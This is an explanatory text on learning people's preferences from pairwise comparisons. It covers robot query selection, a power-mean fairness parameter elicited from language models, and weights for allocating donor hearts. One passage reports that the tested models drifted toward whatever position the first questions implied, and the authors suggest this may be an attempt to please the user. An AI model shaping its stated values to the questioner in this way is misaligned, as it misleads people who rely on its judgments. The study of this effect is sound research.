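A robot can learn what a person wants by showing her two possible movements and asking which she prefers. Each movement has a list of features, such as speed and distance from obstacles, and θ lists the weight she gives each feature. People make mistakes when two movements are about equally good, so in a common model she chooses the movement with features a over the one with features b with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(a−b)·θ)). The robot keeps a probability for every possible θ and, after each answer, multiplies it by the probability of that answer under that θ.

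In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues proposed choosing the question that removes the most volume on average, where volume means total probability before the robot rescales it to 1. If p is the robot's predicted probability that the person will choose a, the expected share removed is

1 − p² − (1−p)².

This is largest, at 1/2, when both answers are equally likely. If answers are exact, the rule therefore amounts to halving the candidate set.

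The rule has a serious flaw when answers are uncertain. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) prove in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that no question scores higher than one comparing two identical movements, even though the robot learns nothing from the answer. The person can only guess, so her answer multiplies the probability of every θ by 1/2. This removes half of the volume, but rescaling the probabilities restores all of it.

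Bıyık and colleagues replace this score with the information gain, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's. They measure both uncertainties in bits, using the binary entropy H from the section on random errors.

| Question | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Identical options | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Half the candidates choose a 60 percent of the time, half choose b 60 percent of the time | 0.50 | 0.03 bits |
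| The same with 90 percent | 0.50 | 0.53 bits |
| Half always choose a, half always choose b | 0.50 | 1 bit |
| 70 percent always choose a, 30 percent always choose b | 0.42 | 0.88 bits |

Volume removal ranks the last question below a choice between identical options, even though the answer to the last question would reveal a lot. In practice, nearly identical options are more likely to be a problem. Suppose a car's passenger wants to merge at somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour, and nothing more is known about her preference. A question comparing 24.9 with 25.1 might be meant to halve this range, but she couldn't tell the two speeds apart.

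### Tests with simulated and real users

In these 2020 experiments, Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores on four simulated tasks, including driving and moving a robot arm. They repeated each experiment 100 times with random weights, and the robot chose from 500,000 possible questions. When it chose by information gain, the estimated weights approached the true ones faster on every task, and the simulated users gave fewer wrong answers, especially to the early questions.

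An "about equal" option reduced wrong answers under both scores and sped up learning with volume removal, but information gain remained faster. The extra option only partly fixes the problem with volume removal. With the settings in these experiments, a question comparing two identical options still removes 0.64 of the volume on average, close to the upper limit of 0.67 for three answers, even though its information gain is zero.

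In the studies with real users, 15 people answered questions about driving and tossing an object in simulation, and 12 answered questions about a physical robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. They did not know which method had produced each question and could not answer "about equal". Participants found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. They also reported fewer indistinguishable pairs, and the difference was significant for driving and tossing. On those two tasks, they preferred the movement that the robot had optimised with weights learned from information gain. Nobody knows a real person's true θ, so researchers can count wrong answers only with simulated users.

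The robot can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. If each question carries a penalty, such as one for the time it takes, the robot should stop when no question's expected information exceeds its penalty. However, neither score guarantees a good sequence of questions. The known guarantee for volume removal applies to the volume before rescaling, which is a poor measure of what the robot has learned.

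Demonstrations can reduce the number of questions needed. In simulation, one demonstration followed by ten questions worked as well as 30 questions alone for driving, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for the robot arm. The robot arm learned more slowly with three demonstrations than with one, because good demonstrations were hard to give and poor ones moved its estimate away from the true weights.

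### A fairness parameter in language models

Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, used a one-dimensional search to study how language models weigh harm to different groups. They assume that a model judges an outcome by the power mean of the harms s₁, s₂ and so on,

(w₁s₁^p + w₂s₂^p + ...)^(1/p),

and prefers the outcome with the lower value. The weights w are known and reflect the groups' importance. The only unknown is p. At p = 1, the model minimises the average harm, as a utilitarian would. As p grows, the worst-off group counts for more, and at p = ∞ nothing else matters.

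Suppose one outcome harms two equally important groups by 8 and 0, and another harms both by 5. At p = 1, the values are 4 and 5, so the model prefers the first outcome. At p = ∞, they are 8 and 5, so it prefers the second. The preference changes at p = 1.47, so asking whether the model prefers the first outcome is a yes-or-no question about whether p is below 1.47.

The range of possible values of p has no upper end, and equal steps in p have very different effects, so the learner can't try the midpoint. If no harm to the two groups exceeds 1, raising p from 1 to 2 can change an outcome's value by up to 0.21, while raising it from 50 to 51 can change it by at most 0.0003. Becquey and colleagues therefore measure the distance between two values of p by the largest change in an outcome's value that moving from one to the other can cause, and halve the range on that scale. For many equally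 important groups, finding p between q and r takes a number of questions proportional to log(log(r/q)/ε).

They tested GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout, all released by April 2025, so the results may not hold for current models. With ε = 0.0001, the search took at most ten questions on average and never more than 25. In a disaster-relief scenario, the result depended on where the search began. Starting from p = 1, all four models ended up close to utilitarian, while starting from p = ∞, they tended to protect the worst-off group. In 100 runs from each starting point, the groups' weights varied, but the models tended to stay near the first position they were shown.

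Becquey and colleagues suggest that the models may be trying to please the user by agreeing with the position that the first questions imply. They propose mixing in random dilemmas to weaken this effect. Llama 4 was also more protective of the worst-off group in this scenario than Llama 3.3 or Gemma 3.

A binary search converges even if the answers are random, so the small number of questions is not evidence that the models have a stable p.

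### Weights for allocating donor hearts

Zilberstein and colleagues used these methods with people in their heart transplantation study (October 2026 version). When the US transplant system designs scoring rules for organs, it asks participants which of two patient attributes should count for more. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that this confuses means with ends. They instead asked people to compare the results of whole allocation systems, and used an optimisation program to find a policy that achieves the preferred results.

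Each option listed six results, including the years of life gained per donor heart and the distance hearts travel. In one question, the second option had a higher survival rate on the waiting list (67.4 percent versus 53.5) but gave hearts to fewer patients from disadvantaged communities (57.2 percent versus 62.6). Participants could choose either option or answer "too close to call".

The options were hypothetical, so the learner could make any cut. It asked up to 30 questions, each cutting K through its analytic centre. For each question, it took the profile of results that points in the same direction as the centre and shifted it both ways along the direction in which θ seemed most uncertain. A person with the centre's weights would find the two shifted profiles equally good, so the cut passes exactly through the centre and no random budget is needed.

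This phase can stall before K is small enough, so a second phase guarantees the precision. Among profiles of length 1, a person likes best the one that points in the same direction as θ, so finding her favourite profile also finds her weights. The learner starts with millions of profiles and repeats three steps.

1. It draws a small random sample and asks the participant enough comparisons to rank it.
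2. It discards every profile that can't beat the top-ranked one under any weights that fit the answers. If she prefers a to b and b to c, for example, c can't be her favourite, and neither can a profile that is no better than c in every respect.
3. It draws a new sample from the remaining profiles, which includes the current favourite.

On average, this takes at most about d²·log²(1/ε) questions, apart from a logarithmic factor. This guarantee is weaker than the one for Ge and colleagues' attribute-by-attribute search. In simulations with six weights, the combined method needed nearly as few questions as that search, while the second phase alone needed more than 100 at high precision. When the simulated answers contained errors near indifference, the combined method's estimates were 30 percent more accurate than those of the attribute-by-attribute search. When the errors were large, estimates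 were still off by up to about 0.35 instead of the intended 0.05.

The 26 participants, recruited from academic communities, answered between 17 and 74 questions each, with an average of 39.8. Zilberstein and colleagues excluded people who gave up, typically after about eight questions, so the average covers only people who finished.

| Result of the allocation system | Average weight | Standard deviation between participants |
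|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplants within one year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplants for biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplants for socio-economically disadvantaged patients | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Distance that hearts travel | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Participants disagreed considerably, especially about survival on the waiting list and patients whose biology makes a match harder to find. Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the weights and optimised an allocation policy for those averages. On US data from April to December 2019, this policy achieved 95 percent of the score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66 percent for the current policy.

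A much simpler policy achieved 92 percent without using the weights, by giving each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years. The new policy's main advantage was a fairer distribution. It gave hearts to 66.2 percent of socio-economically disadvantaged patients instead of 60.8, and to 59.5 percent of biologically disadvantaged patients instead of 56.2. Survival on the waiting list had the second-largest weight but hardly affected the comparison, because it was between 87.3 and 87.6 percent under every policy. The policy results are therefore a weak test of whether the learner found the right weights.

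### How well fixed linear weights fit the answers

Bıyık and colleagues simulated users, and Wei and colleagues simulated survey respondents. In both cases, the simulated people follow the utility model that the method assumes. Results from these simulations can therefore show which questions find the model's weights fastest, but not whether real people have such weights.

In a more direct test in the heart study, each participant answered ten random questions after the search, and Zilberstein and colleagues checked whether her estimated weights predicted the answers. The weights predicted 80.0 percent of the answers that expressed a preference. The figure falls to 75.8 percent if "too close to call" answers are included and counted as correct only when the weights give an exact tie.

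Accuracy rises from 80.0 to 93.6 percent if a prediction also counts as correct when the chosen option's weighted score is at most 0.1 below the other's. About two thirds of the mistakes therefore involved fairly close pairs, where a small error in the weights or a careless answer is enough to explain them. However, a margin of 0.1 is generous, because with the group's average weights it covers at least a tenth of the range between the worst and best possible profiles. The other third are harder to explain by near-indifference and could come from random slips or nonlinear preferences.

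Zilberstein and colleagues gave three language models the participants' choices and written explanations to look for something that linear weights miss. Thirteen participants had provided explanations, and the linear weights predicted 82.3 percent of their answers. The language models predicted between 64.6 and 73.1 percent without the linear weights, and the best result with them was 79.2 percent.

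The gap between 82.3 and 79.2 percent is only four of the 130 answers in this comparison. The result supports linear weights as a practical summary, but it isn't strong evidence that preferences are linear. A language model may be bad at this kind of prediction, and the study didn't fit a curved utility function to the same answers. Curved functions would also have to be fairly simple, since learning an arbitrary monotone utility can take exponentially many questions.

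Other researchers have relaxed the linear model. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (Zhang, Delage and Xu, 2026) extends the polyhedral method to prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses differently and misjudge probabilities. The unknown value of a sum of money is then multiplied by an unknown probability weight, so an ordinary choice between lotteries no longer produces a flat cut. Zhang, Delage and Xu therefore design four special types of question whose answers do produce flat cuts. For robots, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) covers rewards that have no fixed formula, have several distinct modes or change over time.

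The heart study can't show whether a person's weights stay fixed over time, because the ten test questions came immediately after the search. Someone could answer consistently for half an hour and have different priorities a month later. The language models in the fairness study were inconsistent even from one search to the next. A learner can detect this kind of instability by running the search twice, once from each end of the range. This doubles the number of questions, but the fairness parameter still takes only about 20 on average.
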